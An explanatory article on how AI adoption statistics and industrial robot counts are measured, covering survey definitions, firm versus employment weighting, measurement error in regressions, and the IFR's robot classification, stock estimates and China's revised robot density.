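# How flawed adoption statistics shape forecasts of AI labour market disruption

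## What adoption statistics measure and what forecasts need from them

AI adoption statistics estimate how many firms or workers use artificial intelligence, or how much of their work they do with it. Government agencies, universities, polling companies and AI companies all publish them, and economists use them to forecast how many jobs the technology will change or remove. Forecasters need these figures because software that could do part of a job has no effect on that job until somebody uses it. The published figures differ widely. In surveys from around early 2025, 35 to 40 percent of American workers reported using AI on the job, while the main survey of American firms put adoption at 5 to 7 percent.

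That firm survey is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), which the US Census Bureau runs every two weeks. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the gap mostly to measurement, above all to a Census question that covered only AI used in producing goods or services. Other sources disagree too. *Measuring AI Uptake in the Workplace* (Crane, Green and Soto, 2025) found rates from 5 to about 40 percent among firm surveys alone. Goldschlag's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* collected estimates of the share of businesses using AI in 2025, which range from 9 to 78 percent.

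### What counts as adoption

In the loosest sense, adoption means access, where a firm has paid for a tool or made one available. Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, counts a customer as an adopter when it pays for an AI product. By September 2026 more than half of the businesses in Ramp's data did so, according to the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). The data cover only Ramp's customers, and Goldschlag warns that they do not represent firms in general, so the post's reference to "all businesses" is too broad. Payment records also miss free chatbots and do not show whether anyone used a tool after the firm bought it.

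The Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey of about 5,000 American adults, measures any use of generative AI at work with the question "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 45 percent of workers answered yes in May 2026. The question sets no minimum, so somebody who once had a chatbot draft an email can count the same as a programmer who works with one all day. But workers may overlook AI built into other software, so Bick and colleagues treat their rate as a lower bound.

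Fewer workers in that survey report regular use than any use. In November 2025, 40.7 percent reported any use, 35.2 percent reported use in the previous week and 12 percent reported daily use, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). A Gallup poll from early 2026 found a similar pattern, with half of workers using AI at least a few times a year, 28 percent at least a few times a week and 13 percent every day (The Common Sense, *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work*, 2026).

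Intensity of use, meaning how much an adopter uses the technology, is lower still. According to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, 39.2 percent of employed adults in the second quarter of 2026 had used generative AI for work in the previous week, but it assisted only 6.3 percent of work hours, and workers estimated that it saved 2.2 percent of hours. These figures rest on workers' own guesses about their time. The pattern was similar among executives. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives and found that more than two thirds used AI regularly, for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

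The narrowest meaning is replacement, where AI takes over a task that a person used to do. This matters most for job losses, and firms report little of it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses AI questions that the Census Bureau added to the BTOS between November 2025 and February 2026. Two thirds of firms using AI said they used it only to help with tasks. Among firms that had replaced tasks, 71 percent had replaced only a small number. About 117,000 businesses answered, around 10 percent of those the Bureau approached, and they may differ from those that did not answer.

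### Counting firms and counting workers

Even when everyone agrees on what adoption means, a survey of firms yields two different averages: a firm-weighted rate, which counts each firm once, and an employment-weighted rate, which weights each firm by its number of workers. The choice matters a great deal in the United States, where firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9 percent of firms but provide 56.2 percent of jobs, according to Allen.

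An invented economy of 1,000 firms makes the arithmetic visible.

| | Small firms | Large firms | Whole economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Workers per firm | 10 | 1,000 | – |
| Total workers | 9,900 | 10,000 | 19,900 |
| Firms using AI | 99 | 8 | 107 |
| Workers in firms using AI | 990 | 8,000 | 8,990 |

The firm-weighted rate is 107 out of 1,000 firms, or 10.7 percent. The employment-weighted rate is 8,990 out of 19,900 workers, or 45.2 percent, and it counts everyone employed at an adopting firm, whether or not they use AI. If two in five workers at the adopting firms use AI, and one in ten workers elsewhere does so on their own initiative, the share of workers who use it is 23.6 percent. All three figures are correct measures of different things.

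The firm-weighted and employment-weighted rates can also show different trends. If the last two large firms adopt AI, the firm-weighted rate rises by 0.2 percentage points and the employment-weighted rate by about 10. If 100 more small firms adopt it instead, the firm-weighted rate rises by 10 points and the employment-weighted rate by about 5. An analyst who follows only one rate could therefore see rapid growth in adoption or almost none, depending on which rate it is.

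Among real firms, as in the table, adoption is highest in the largest. In October 2026, 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees reported using AI, against 21 to 24 percent of firms in the size classes below 50, according to Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. For the winter of 2025–26, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18 percent of firms used AI, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by employment. The Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty, which polls executives, produced an employment-weighted rate of 78 percent in November 2025, so differences in questions and samples must help explain the gap between the two weighted rates. Allen reads the 78 percent as an upper bound on access to AI tools at work, but access could be slightly higher because staff at the other firms can open a free chatbot.

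The choice between firm and employment weights can also change how industries rank in AI use. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) compared AI use in 2017, from an older Census survey, with BTOS adoption in 2025–26. Across sectors, the share of firms using AI in 2017 had a correlation of 0.89 with later adoption. The share of employment in AI-using firms had a correlation of only 0.32, because a few large companies in retail, transportation and manufacturing drove that share. Part of the difference arises because the later figure was also weighted by firm. Still, a researcher who picks "high-AI sectors" will pick different ones under the two weights.

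### The forecast chain

A simple forecast of the effect on jobs multiplies three numbers:

**change in labour demand = E × A × D**

E is the share of work that is exposed, meaning that AI could do it or speed it up substantially. A is the share of that exposed work in which people actually use AI. D is the proportional change in the labour needed to produce the same output where they use it. With invented values of 40 percent for E, 25 percent for A and −20 percent for D, labour demand falls by 2 percent before any offsetting job creation. An error in A causes a proportional error in the forecast loss, so doubling the adoption rate doubles the loss.

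A has to be a share of work, but most published adoption rates are shares of firms or people. Suppose a forecaster sets A to 39.2 percent, the share of employed adults who used generative AI in the previous week. In the same survey, AI assisted 6.3 percent of all work hours. If those hours all fall within exposed work, 6.3 percent equals E × A, and with E at 40 percent, A is about 16 percent. Although the 39.2 percent figure is quoted correctly, using it as A makes the forecast job loss about two and a half times too large.

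Bick and colleagues write a more detailed version of the chain for productivity. For each task, they multiply its share of all work by the share of its workers who use AI for it and by the productivity gain among those users, then sum the results. Calculating this task by task matters when adoption is higher in tasks with larger gains, as it should be if workers adopt AI where it helps most. Suppose two exposed tasks are of equal size. In the first, adoption is 80 percent and AI saves users 25 percent of the labour; in the second, adoption is 20 percent and the saving is 5 percent. The true average saving is 10.5 percent, but multiplying average adoption (50 percent) by the average saving (15 percent) gives 7.5 percent. Using averages would instead overstate the saving if, for example, confidentiality rules kept AI out of the tasks where it could save most.

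Exposure scores inform E. They rate how much of an occupation's work AI could affect, usually from the task lists in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. They do not measure how much workers use AI. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026), which reconciles several such scores, treats applicability and adoption as separate quantities. The scores also tend to count tasks without weighting them by time, so a task that takes five minutes a week can count as much as one that takes two days.

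Surveys help estimate A, and worker surveys come closer to it than firm surveys do, because a company gives one answer for all its employees, from accountants to drivers. Usage logs, the records that AI companies keep of real conversations, show how users divide their use among tasks, but they lack a denominator. For example, *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), which examines firms that subscribe to ChatGPT Enterprise, can give each job category's share of active users but no adoption rate by role, because its data don't include the total number of employees in each role.

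D has the weakest evidence of the three. The evidence comes from experiments on particular tasks, reports of time saved and firms' own accounts of their headcount, none of which measures D across the economy. Time saved is an imperfect substitute because a worker who finishes an hour early may start on something else.

### Adoption and the direction of the employment effect

Suppose an agency has ten translators who each complete ten documents a week. AI raises each translator's output to 12.5, so eight can now produce the old total of 100. If orders stay at 100 documents, two jobs go. If cheaper translation raises orders to 150, the agency needs twelve translators. The adoption rate is 100 percent in both cases. Employment grows only if orders grow by more than productivity does, which here means above 125 documents a week. Higher adoption increases both the labour saved and the scope for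 extra demand, so forecasters cannot tell from the adoption rate whether employment will rise or fall.

Firms' reports are consistent with this. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, compared two rounds of Census answers. In the winter of 2023–24, when about 5 percent of firms used AI, 2.8 percent said that it had increased their employment and 2.6 percent that it had reduced it. Two years later, measured adoption was about 18 percent, partly because of a broader question, but only 2.3 percent reported an increase in employment and 2.0 percent a reduction. These figures count firms, so a large employer's cuts count the same as a small one's, and a firm that stopped hiring may well have answered "no change". In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked survey answers from 25,000 workers in exposed occupations to official records and found no effect on earnings or hours, ruling out effects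 larger than 1 percent.

How firms use AI seems to matter more than whether they use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that firms are more likely to report job cuts when they use AI in more business functions and invest more in it. Workers' use of AI for their own tasks has no significant link with job cuts after controlling for those two factors. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) reach a related result from theory in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*. Labour demand falls as the average exposure of a worker's tasks to AI rises, but this average alone does not determine the effect on employment, because AI also affects workers' productivity indirectly.

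### How researchers estimate effects, and how errors get in

Most estimates of AI's effect on jobs come from regressions. A regression fits a line through data, and the slope of that line, called the coefficient, is how much the outcome differs, on average, when the explanatory variable is one unit higher. If employment growth is one percentage point lower in occupations where AI use is ten points higher, the coefficient is −0.1. The coefficient alone shows only an association, since something else may drive both AI use and employment growth.

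Now suppose that the measured adoption rate equals the true rate plus random noise. The noise scatters occupations sideways along the axis without changing their employment, and the line comes out too flat:

**estimated coefficient = true coefficient × V / (V + N)**

V is the variance (the spread) of the true rates and N is the variance of the noise. When the two are equal, the researcher finds half the true effect. Hausman (2001), in *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis*, calls this shrinkage the "Iron law of econometrics".

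The law holds only for classical error, which is unrelated to the true value or to anything else in the regression. Bound, Brown and Mathiowetz note in *Measurement error in survey data* that most discussions of measurement error assume it. Errors in answers to a yes-or-no question about AI use cannot be classical, because a firm that uses AI can only err by answering no, and a firm that does not can only err by answering yes. As *The neglected problem of measurement error in categorical data* (1985) points out, the error is therefore negatively correlated with the true value. Such errors also distort the average. If 10 percent of firms use AI, and one in ten users and one in ten non-users answer wrongly, the survey will show 18 percent.

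Error can also rise with the very thing that researchers want to measure. Computer and mathematical occupations produce 32 percent of consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude and hold 3.4 percent of American jobs, so a score based on those logs exaggerates exposure where exposure is already high. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, model the measured score as λ times true exposure plus noise, which gives:

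**estimated coefficient = true coefficient × λκ / (λ²κ + 1)**

Here κ is the variance of true exposure divided by the variance of the noise. With κ at 10, the estimate is 91 percent of the true coefficient when λ is 1 (no distortion), 49 percent when λ is 2, and 143 percent when λ is 0.5. The estimate can therefore be too large or too small, and more conversations from the same users will not correct it. When Yin and Ogut replaced consumer logs with enterprise logs from the same company, the estimated employment effect changed sign. Under the formula, that can happen only if λ is negative; otherwise the noise must be correlated with other causes of employment.

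An instrumental variable, which shifts adoption but has no other connection with the outcome, can remedy some of these problems. If an employer hands out AI licences by lottery, for example, winning raises a worker's AI use and doesn't otherwise affect the hours they work. A researcher can then estimate the effect of AI use on hours worked by dividing the difference in hours worked between winners and losers by the difference in their AI use. Random errors in reported use average out. But if winning also makes workers better at noticing and reporting their use, the measured difference in use will be too large and the estimated effect too small.

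Difference-in-differences compares the change in one group with the change in another. If annual employment growth falls from 1 percent to −1 percent in exposed occupations after the release of ChatGPT, and from 2 percent to 1 percent in other occupations, the estimate is −2 minus −1, or −1 percentage point. The subtraction removes shocks that hit both groups equally, but the method assumes that the groups would have moved in parallel without AI. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* found that they had not moved in parallel before 2022, with highly exposed occupations gaining jobs in 2020 and 2021, when professional work went remote. Leaving out the COVID years changed the employment coefficient from negative to 0.042, with a standard error of 0.114, which is indistinguishable from zero.

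### Robots as a precedent

Research on industrial robots has long shown how such errors affect estimates. Most research on robots and jobs relies on one dataset, from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the trade association that compiles the main worldwide robot statistics. The data go back to the 1990s, and economists have re-analysed them often enough to show how a change in classification or price adjustment alters an estimate. The comparison with AI is weak in other respects. A robot is an easily counted machine that a firm buys once, whereas AI is a service that changes from month to month under the same product name. Yin and Ogut observe that measures of robot exposure stay fixed once researchers have built them, while measures from AI logs change with prices and product launches. Employers also often do not know how much AI is being used. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026),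 which compared European surveys of firms and workers from 2024, found that workers in some groups reported much more use than their firms did, which fits staff using chatbots on their own initiative. In other groups the firms reported more, probably because of back-end systems that their workers never see.

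## How industrial robots are defined, classified and counted

Factories worldwide installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, bringing the number in use to 5 million, according to the IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). The installation figure comes mostly from suppliers' records. The IFR estimates the number in use, which it calls the operational stock, from past installations, because nobody surveys the world's factories to count the robots still running.

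### Who collects the data, and for whom

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) began compiling world robot statistics in 1973 and worked with the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) from the federation's founding in 1987. Between 2003 and 2005 the work passed to the IFR's own statistical department, based at the German mechanical engineering association in Frankfurt. Robot suppliers, national robotics associations and research institutes can join the IFR, but companies that only use robots cannot. This history comes from *Tracking the Rise of Robots*, a detailed guide to the database by Jurkat, Klump and Schneider (2021), who published a shorter version in 2022. They are economists at Goethe University Frankfurt, but not complete outsiders, because Schneider also worked at the engineering association.

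Each year suppliers fill in two questionnaires. They report installations by country and application, such as welding or painting, in one, and by country and customer industry in the other. The statistical department checks that the totals agree, compares them with figures from national associations and removes double counting. It also uses the associations' figures to fill gaps left by companies that do not report. Because the questionnaires are separate, the results do not show how many welding robots work in furniture factories, for example.

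Jurkat and colleagues put the coverage at more than 90 percent of the world market for industrial robots, but it has been uneven. Müller (2025) explains in *World Robotics 2025*, the IFR's annual report, that the Chinese association can legally pass on only its own members' figures, and that before 2004 the North American data covered only the regional association's members.

Suppliers also do not always know where a robot ends up. The IFR wants them to report installations at the customer's site but accepts shipment figures instead. Many robots go first to a system integrator, a firm that builds them into complete production lines. If a German integrator exports a finished line to Poland without telling the supplier, the IFR counts those robots in Germany. When suppliers report shipments, a robot that ships in December and starts work in March is counted in the earlier year. Müller warns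 that such errors carry over into the estimated stock.

The IFR collects the data mainly to provide, in Müller's words, "information on the robotics industry to the robotics industry". Suppliers that take part receive the results free, and the IFR recommends using the results in marketing and in negotiations with investors. Anyone else pays 2,500 euros for the reports and database, according to the IFR's *World Robotics 2026* (2026). A committee of robot suppliers decides how to classify the data, which helps explain why the car and electronics industries, the largest customers, are broken down in much finer detail than other industries. Economists began using the data later, and Jurkat and colleagues note that the IFR does not feel responsible for making its figures compatible with other research data.

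### What counts as an industrial robot

The IFR largely follows the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) definition of an industrial robot, with some changes. A machine has to meet every part of the definition to count as one.

| Term | Meaning | What falls outside |
|---|---|---|
| Automatically controlled | It follows a stored program | Arms that a person steers with a joystick |
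| Reprogrammable | Users can change its motions without altering the mechanism | Machines whose mechanism fixes their motions |
| Multipurpose | Users can adapt it to a different application, by physical changes if necessary | Conveyors, lifts, knitting machines |
| Manipulator | It has segments that turn or slide relative to one another | Vehicles without an arm |
| Three or more axes | Its program controls at least three linear or rotary motions | Simpler one- and two-axis devices |
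| Fixed or mobile | It can stand in one place or ride on a platform | The platform itself |
| For industrial automation | Its intended and typical use is industrial | Most service robots, such as robot vacuum cleaners |

The IFR also leaves out "dedicated" robots, which are designed for one machine and controlled by it. Müller's examples include equipment that loads machine tools, machines that assemble circuit boards, and automated storage systems. A robot with its own controller counts even if it only ever serves one machine, so the statistics include the robots that move silicon wafers around chip factories.

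These boundaries suit an industry measuring its market but are awkward for research on jobs, because a conveyor or an automated warehouse can replace workers without adding a robot to the count. Jurkat and colleagues advise treating the robot figures as a proxy for automation in general. That proxy works only where adoption of robots and other machines rises together.

The IFR classes most mobile robots as service robots rather than industrial robots because they have no arm, and it reports them in a separate publication. If somebody mounts an arm on one, the arm counts as an industrial robot and the platform as a service robot. Sales of professional service robots, which include mobile robots in warehouses, rose by 24 percent according to IFR's *Weltweiter Absatz professioneller Service-Roboter steigt um 24 Prozent* (2026), while installations of industrial robots rose by 11 percent.

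The IFR counts only robots sold on the open market, so it also misses robots that companies build for their own use. Jurkat and colleagues point out that Amazon, which critics often cite, is a poor example of this gap because its mobile warehouse robots have no arms and would not count as industrial robots even if Amazon sold them. Amazon bought the warehouse robot maker Kiva Systems in 2012 and had more than 200,000 mobile robots in its warehouses by the end of 2019.

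The IFR counts every robot with a typically industrial structure as industrial, including some that do no industrial work. An arm that mixes drinks in a bar or assists in surgery therefore appears in both the industrial and the service statistics, and adding the two counts it twice. Starting with the data for 2024, separate classes for service and medical applications let users remove the overlap.

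### What a change of definition did to Japan's figures

Until 2000, Japan's figures included dedicated machines, mainly those that insert components into circuit boards. Japan switched to the narrower definition in 2001, and *2001: EU robot sales reach record levels* noted at the time that this made the years hard to compare. Recorded robot sales in Japan fell nearly 40 percent, from almost 47,000 in 2000 to 28,400 in 2001.

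According to *2001 was a record year for robot investment in Europe* (2003), a summary of the UNECE's survey, world sales dropped by 21 percent, from almost 99,000 to 78,100, "mainly as a result of plummeting sales in Japan" and a depressed American market. Japan accounted for about 18,600 of the roughly 20,900-unit decline. Outside Japan and South Korea, whose figures also included all types of robots, sales fell by only 3 percent.

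Some of the Japanese decline was probably real, since American sales fell by 17 percent in the same year. The published totals do not separate the real decline from the effect of the new definition. If, for example, 12,000 of the 47,000 machines sold in 2000 had been dedicated ones, sales on the narrower definition would have fallen from 35,000 to 28,400, or 19 percent, and the new definition would account for about two thirds of the recorded drop.

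Japan's stock figures continued to reflect the old definition because dedicated machines already counted stayed in them until the end of their assumed service life. The 2004 survey reported about 320 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees in Japan and 148 in Germany, with a warning, reprinted by New Atlas, that the two figures were not comparable. Jurkat and colleagues think comparisons with Japan should have improved since at least 2010, but they still leave Japan out of their country averages. *UN World Robot Statistics 1999* also cautioned that some countries might include automatic circuit-board assembly equipment that others left out.

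### Matching robots to industries

To study how robots affect jobs, economists have to match the IFR's robot counts to employment figures for the same industries. Those figures come from statistical offices, many of which use or adapt the International Standard Industrial Classification (ISIC), the United Nations' list of industries. The IFR derives its industry classes from ISIC but has changed them to suit its members. It has eleven broad classes for manufacturing and six for everything else, one of which covers most services, from shops to hospitals.

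Car parts cause the most trouble. ISIC puts tyres with rubber products, car windows with glass and car batteries with electrical equipment. The IFR classes them all as automotive parts because so many of its members' customers supply the car industry. Suppose rubber and plastics companies employ 50,000 people and use 1,500 robots, 1,000 of them in car tyre factories. The IFR's rubber and plastics class will include only 500 robots. Dividing that by ISIC employment gives 10 robots per 1,000 workers, when the true figure is 30. The car industry's figures will include the other 1,000 robots but not the workers who make the tyres.

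Jurkat and colleagues published a conversion table that moves rubber and glass parts back to their ISIC industries. There is no clean way to reassign electrical parts, because the IFR puts spark plugs, alternators, batteries and relays in one class of car parts, while ISIC counts only the spark plugs and alternators as car parts.

### Robots without an industry

Many robots in the data are not assigned to an industry. Between 1993 and 2019, an average of 45.2 percent of a country's robot stock was in the "unspecified" class, according to Jurkat and colleagues. In Western and Northern Europe, the average was 27.9 percent. These averages give a country with a few hundred robots the same weight as Germany. In the combined world stock, where countries with more robots count for more, the unspecified share was 19.7 percent.

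The average unspecified share across countries fell from 74.3 percent in 1993–2004 to 33.9 percent in 2005–2019, after suppliers began reporting their installations by country, industry and application. But it rose in Germany, France and Italy, which are among the largest European markets. Almost every robot in these countries was assigned to an industry until about 2005. By 2019 the unspecified share had reached about 13 percent in Germany and France and 24 percent in Italy. A researcher who counts only robots assigned to named industries in these countries will therefore underestimate robot growth there.

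Robots end up in this class either because the supplier does not know the customer's industry, which is common when robots are sold through a reseller or integrator, or because the IFR knows the industry but cannot publish it. Because the IFR's members compete with one another, antitrust rules require it to keep each company's sales secret. Starting with the data for 2014, it has therefore published a figure only if at least four companies contributed to it.

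Suppose three suppliers sell a total of 60 robots to pharmaceutical and cosmetics companies in one country. Because there are fewer than four suppliers, the IFR counts the 60 robots under "chemical products, unspecified" and shows a zero for pharmaceuticals and cosmetics. If the chemical class also has fewer than four suppliers, the IFR moves the robots to "all other manufacturing branches" and, if necessary, to the unspecified class for the whole economy. If a fourth supplier enters the market the next year and the total reaches 65, the published figure for pharmaceuticals and cosmetics jumps from 0 to 65, although installations rose by only five.

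Jurkat and colleagues call these entries "false" zeros. They can only lower a figure, and they occur where few suppliers are active, typically in small countries and small industries, so they are not random noise that merely flattens a regression line. In very small markets the IFR hides the whole breakdown and reports several countries together, such as those of the Balkans. The rule does not apply to regions and continents, so the countries' figures for an industry often do not add up to the regional total. The rule does not apply to stocks either, so researchers can catch some false zeros by looking for industries whose stock rises in a year with no recorded installations.

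### Reallocating the unspecified robots

Researchers who want complete industry figures usually assign the unspecified robots to industries themselves. Jurkat and colleagues calculate each industry's average share of a country's robots in the years with a breakdown, then split every year's unspecified robots in the same proportions. This method assumes that the unspecified robots resemble the others and, where a country has no early breakdown, that its mix of industries has not changed.

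In a hypothetical country where the mix does change, all 1,000 robots in 1998 are recorded as unspecified, although 800 of them are in car factories. By 2018 the country has 4,000 robots, half of them in car factories, and the average share in car factories across the years with a breakdown is also half.

| | Car industry, 1998 | Other industries, 1998 | Car industry, 2018 | Other industries, 2018 |
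|---|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 800 | 200 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| After reallocation | 500 | 500 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The car industry's robots actually increased 2.5-fold and those of other industries tenfold, but after reallocation both appear to have increased fourfold. Many studies of robots and jobs test whether employment fell more in the industries where robots spread faster, and here reallocation has removed the difference in speed. The distortion is smaller where only a small share of robots is unspecified, as in Germany.

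### Estimating how many robots are still in use

For every country except Japan, the IFR estimates the robot stock by adding up the last twelve years of installations, so each robot counts fully for twelve years and then drops out of the count. Japan's association supplies its own figure, which Jurkat and colleagues describe as roughly the sum of ten years of installations. Comparing Japan with Germany therefore mixes two different assumed service lives.

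Economists normally assume instead that machinery loses a fixed share of its value or capacity every year:

**stock this year = (1 − δ) × stock last year + installations this year**

Here δ is the annual depreciation rate. Jurkat and colleagues calculated stocks with rates of 5, 10 and 15 percent, following Graetz and Michaels, who wrote one of the first major studies based on the IFR data. The results can differ in direction as well as size. Suppose a country starts with no robots and installs 100 a year for six years, 200 a year for the next six, and 100 a year after that.

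| End of year | Twelve-year rule | 5 percent | 10 percent | 15 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 600 | 530 | 469 | 415 |
| 12 | 1,800 | 1,449 | 1,186 | 987 |
| 18 | 1,800 | 1,595 | 1,099 | 788 |
| 24 | 1,200 | 1,702 | 1,053 | 712 |

Between years 12 and 18, the stock is flat under the twelve-year rule, rises by 10 percent with 5 percent depreciation, and falls by 20 percent with 15 percent depreciation. Over the next six years, the stock under the twelve-year rule drops by a third although installations have not changed, because the robots installed during the boom are removed from the count as they reach twelve years old. Researchers using this measure to study employment in those years would be looking for the effects of a decline in robots that may not have happened.

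In the real data, a rate of 5 percent comes closest to the IFR's own stocks. This doesn't mean robots wear out at 5 percent a year, because under the twelve-year rule the share of the stock removed each year depends on how many robots the country bought twelve years earlier. In the invented country, that share is zero until year 12, 5.6 percent in years 13 to 18, and more than 15 percent by year 24. Where installations have grown quickly, few robots are old enough to be removed, so the rate looks low.

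Neither approach is clearly right for research on jobs. A single robot probably does the same work in its tenth year as in its second, which favours the IFR's rule. But robots in a large stock break down or become obsolete at different ages, so the total should shrink gradually.

The IFR itself has doubts about the twelve-year service life it assumes. A pilot study with major manufacturers in 2000 suggested that the true average might be closer to fifteen years. The UNECE and the IFR estimated the world stock at the end of 2001 at 757,000 robots assuming a service life of twelve years and 1,020,000 assuming fifteen. Tax write-off periods are much shorter, at five or six years in Germany and five in the United States, but Müller thinks that they understate actual service lives because owners can refurbish their robots. He also expects the low-cost robots of recent years to last less than five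 years. If they make up a growing share of sales, the twelve-year rule will increasingly overstate the stock. The IFR plans to keep the rule anyway because it sees no feasible way of observing the real number.

### Checks against other data

Jurkat and colleagues checked the IFR's installation figures against Comtrade, the United Nations' trade database, and found a correlation of 0.81 with the value of robot imports but only 0.29 with the number of robots. The weaker correlation is little evidence against the IFR's figures, because Comtrade omits robots that a country makes for itself and some countries record quantities in kilograms or even litres. For Malaysia in 2015, Comtrade shows about 437,000 more robots than the IFR does, almost twice the IFR's figure for installations worldwide.

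Jurkat and colleagues cite a German company survey in which the number of robots per worker in each industry correlated at 0.84 with the IFR's figures for 2018, or 0.96 within manufacturing alone. In Denmark, customs records of robot imports followed the IFR's series closely over time. The IFR data therefore seem to rank manufacturing industries well, at least in countries with good coverage. These correlations do not show whether the counts themselves are accurate, since they would be just as high if the IFR missed half the robots in every industry.

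## Which countries and workers the robot statistics cover

The IFR's database goes back to 1993 and now has 76 geographical entries, but the data for most of them start late or lack detail. Jurkat and colleagues found that only eight countries have data by industry for the whole period: Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the United Kingdom, Sweden, Finland and Norway. Of these, only Germany is among the five countries with the most robots. The other four in the top five, China, Japan, the United States and South Korea, had 70 percent of the world's robots at the end of 2024, based on the shares in Müller's annual report. A study that follows particular industries from the early 1990s can therefore observe them directly only in these eight European countries.

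The sources of the early figures also vary by country. Müller explains that before 2004, national associations provided all the figures for ten markets, and a few suppliers provided those for every other country. The United Kingdom and Sweden are not among the ten, so two of the eight longest industry series seem to begin with partial data. The Chinese association began passing on its members' domestic sales only in 2013, so some of the growth recorded in China around then may reflect better coverage.

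The American series includes Canada and Mexico until 2010 and covers the United States alone from 2011. In 2025, according to the IFR, factories installed almost 38,500 robots in the United States and about 9,200 in Canada and Mexico. If the proportions were the same in 2010, the recorded American total would have dropped by about 19 percent at the changeover without any change in the factories, and a researcher who divided the earlier figures by American employment alone would overstate robots per worker by about 24 percent. Australia's figures have the same problem on a smaller scale, because they include New Zealand until 2004.

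### Countries folded into groups

The IFR arranges its entries in a hierarchy of countries, territory groups, regions, continents and the world. Müller says the scheme represents robot markets rather than political territories. The IFR reports Bosnia-Herzegovina, Croatia, Serbia and Slovenia together as the Balkan group because of its confidentiality rule.

Jurkat and colleagues advise taking regional and world totals from the IFR's own rows instead of adding up countries, because the rows for the four Balkan countries show zeros even though the regional total includes their robots. For example, if Poland installed 3,000 robots in a year, Slovakia 1,000 and the four Balkan countries 600 between them, the regional total would be 4,600, but the country rows would add up to only 4,000.

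The zeros also distort estimates of a country's robot stock that are calculated from its installations. If a country has 4,000 robots and the IFR hides its installations for three years, a researcher who assumes 10 percent annual depreciation will calculate a stock of about 2,900, even if the true number has grown. Jurkat and colleagues say all of a country's installations are hidden in such cases, but Müller mentions only the breakdowns by industry and application, so researchers need to check which figures are missing.

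Small markets can matter for research on jobs. Slovenia has 315 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, the seventh-highest density in the world and higher than that of the United States, but the database does not break down its installations by industry.

### China's robot density

Robot density is the number of robots in a country divided by its number of manufacturing workers, so it also depends on employment data. The IFR long calculated China's density using a workforce figure less than a third of the true size.

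In November 2024 the IFR put China's density for 2023 at 470 robots per 10,000 workers, up from 402 a year earlier. According to the IFR's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024), China had overtaken Germany (429) and Japan (419) to rank third, behind South Korea and Singapore. In the Chinese version, *中国的机器人密度已超越德国和日本* (2024), IFR president Takayuki Ito put China's manufacturing workforce at about 37 million. The next annual report put the density for 2024 at 567.

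Amelia Michael, in *China's Robot Density is Overstated*, worked backwards from the published figures to the number of workers behind them:

**workers = robots in use / density × 10,000**

Dividing the number of robots by robot density gives 12.9 million workers for the United States in 2023, which matches official payroll data. For Japan in 2024 it gives 10.1 million, close to the OECD's estimate of about 10.5 million. For China in 2023, 1.76 million robots and a density of 470 per 10,000 workers give about 37 million. Michael found a similar number, 35.778 million, in China's statistical yearbook under "Urban Non-Private Units", a category that excludes private and rural firms. China's economic census counted about 105 million manufacturing workers at the end of 2023, excluding the self-employed. Using the census count, she calculated a density of 167.

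Michael had no access to the IFR's full report, so she inferred where the 37 million came from. The density for 2024 supports her inference. IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025) gives 2,027,000 robots in use that year, and dividing them by the 35.778 million workers of 2023 produces the density of 567 per 10,000 workers. The IFR therefore seems to have used the previous year's workforce. A similar lag would explain why its density for 2023 implies 37.4 million workers and not 35.8 million.

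In April 2026 the IFR published a new 2024 robot density for China of 166, up 17 percent from 2023, and ranked the country 22nd in the world. It attributed the new figure to updated labour market data from China's National Bureau of Statistics. The bureau had published the census results in December 2024, nine months before the IFR released the earlier figure of 567.

Michael's figure of 167 robots per 10,000 workers and the IFR's 166 refer to different years and different workforces. The IFR reported growth of 17 percent to reach its 2024 figure, which implies a revised 2023 density of about 142 (166 / 1.17). The 2024 figure also implies a workforce of about 122 million (2,027,000 robots / 166 × 10,000), 17 million more than Michael used.

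| Year | Robots in use | Manufacturing workers | Density | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.76 million | 37 million | 470 | IFR, 2024 |
| 2023 | 1.76 million | 105 million | 167 | Michael |
| 2023 | 1.76 million | 124 million | 142 | Implied by the IFR's 2026 revision |
| 2024 | 2.03 million | 36 million | 567 | IFR, 2025 |
| 2024 | 2.03 million | 122 million | 166 | IFR, 2026 |

The extra workers are probably those in household businesses, which China calls self-employed units. According to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Communiqué on the Fifth National Economic Census (No. 2)* (2024), manufacturing had 104.8 million workers in companies and other legal entities and 18.4 million in self-employed units, a total of 123.2 million.

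Those 18.4 million may not belong in the comparison, because the American payroll data leave out the self-employed. But the Chinese units average 3.6 people each, so many of those people must be employees or relatives of the owner, and a similar American workshop might well have its staff on a payroll. Without these units, China's density for 2024 would be about 193. With or without them, it is far below the American figure of 307.

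The narrow workforce figure distorted the trend in robot density as well as the level. Density rose 21 percent, from 470 to 567, using the narrow figure, and 17 percent after the revision. The number of robots grew by about 15 percent. The rest of each increase came from a drop in employment, which was faster in the narrow category than in Chinese manufacturing as a whole.

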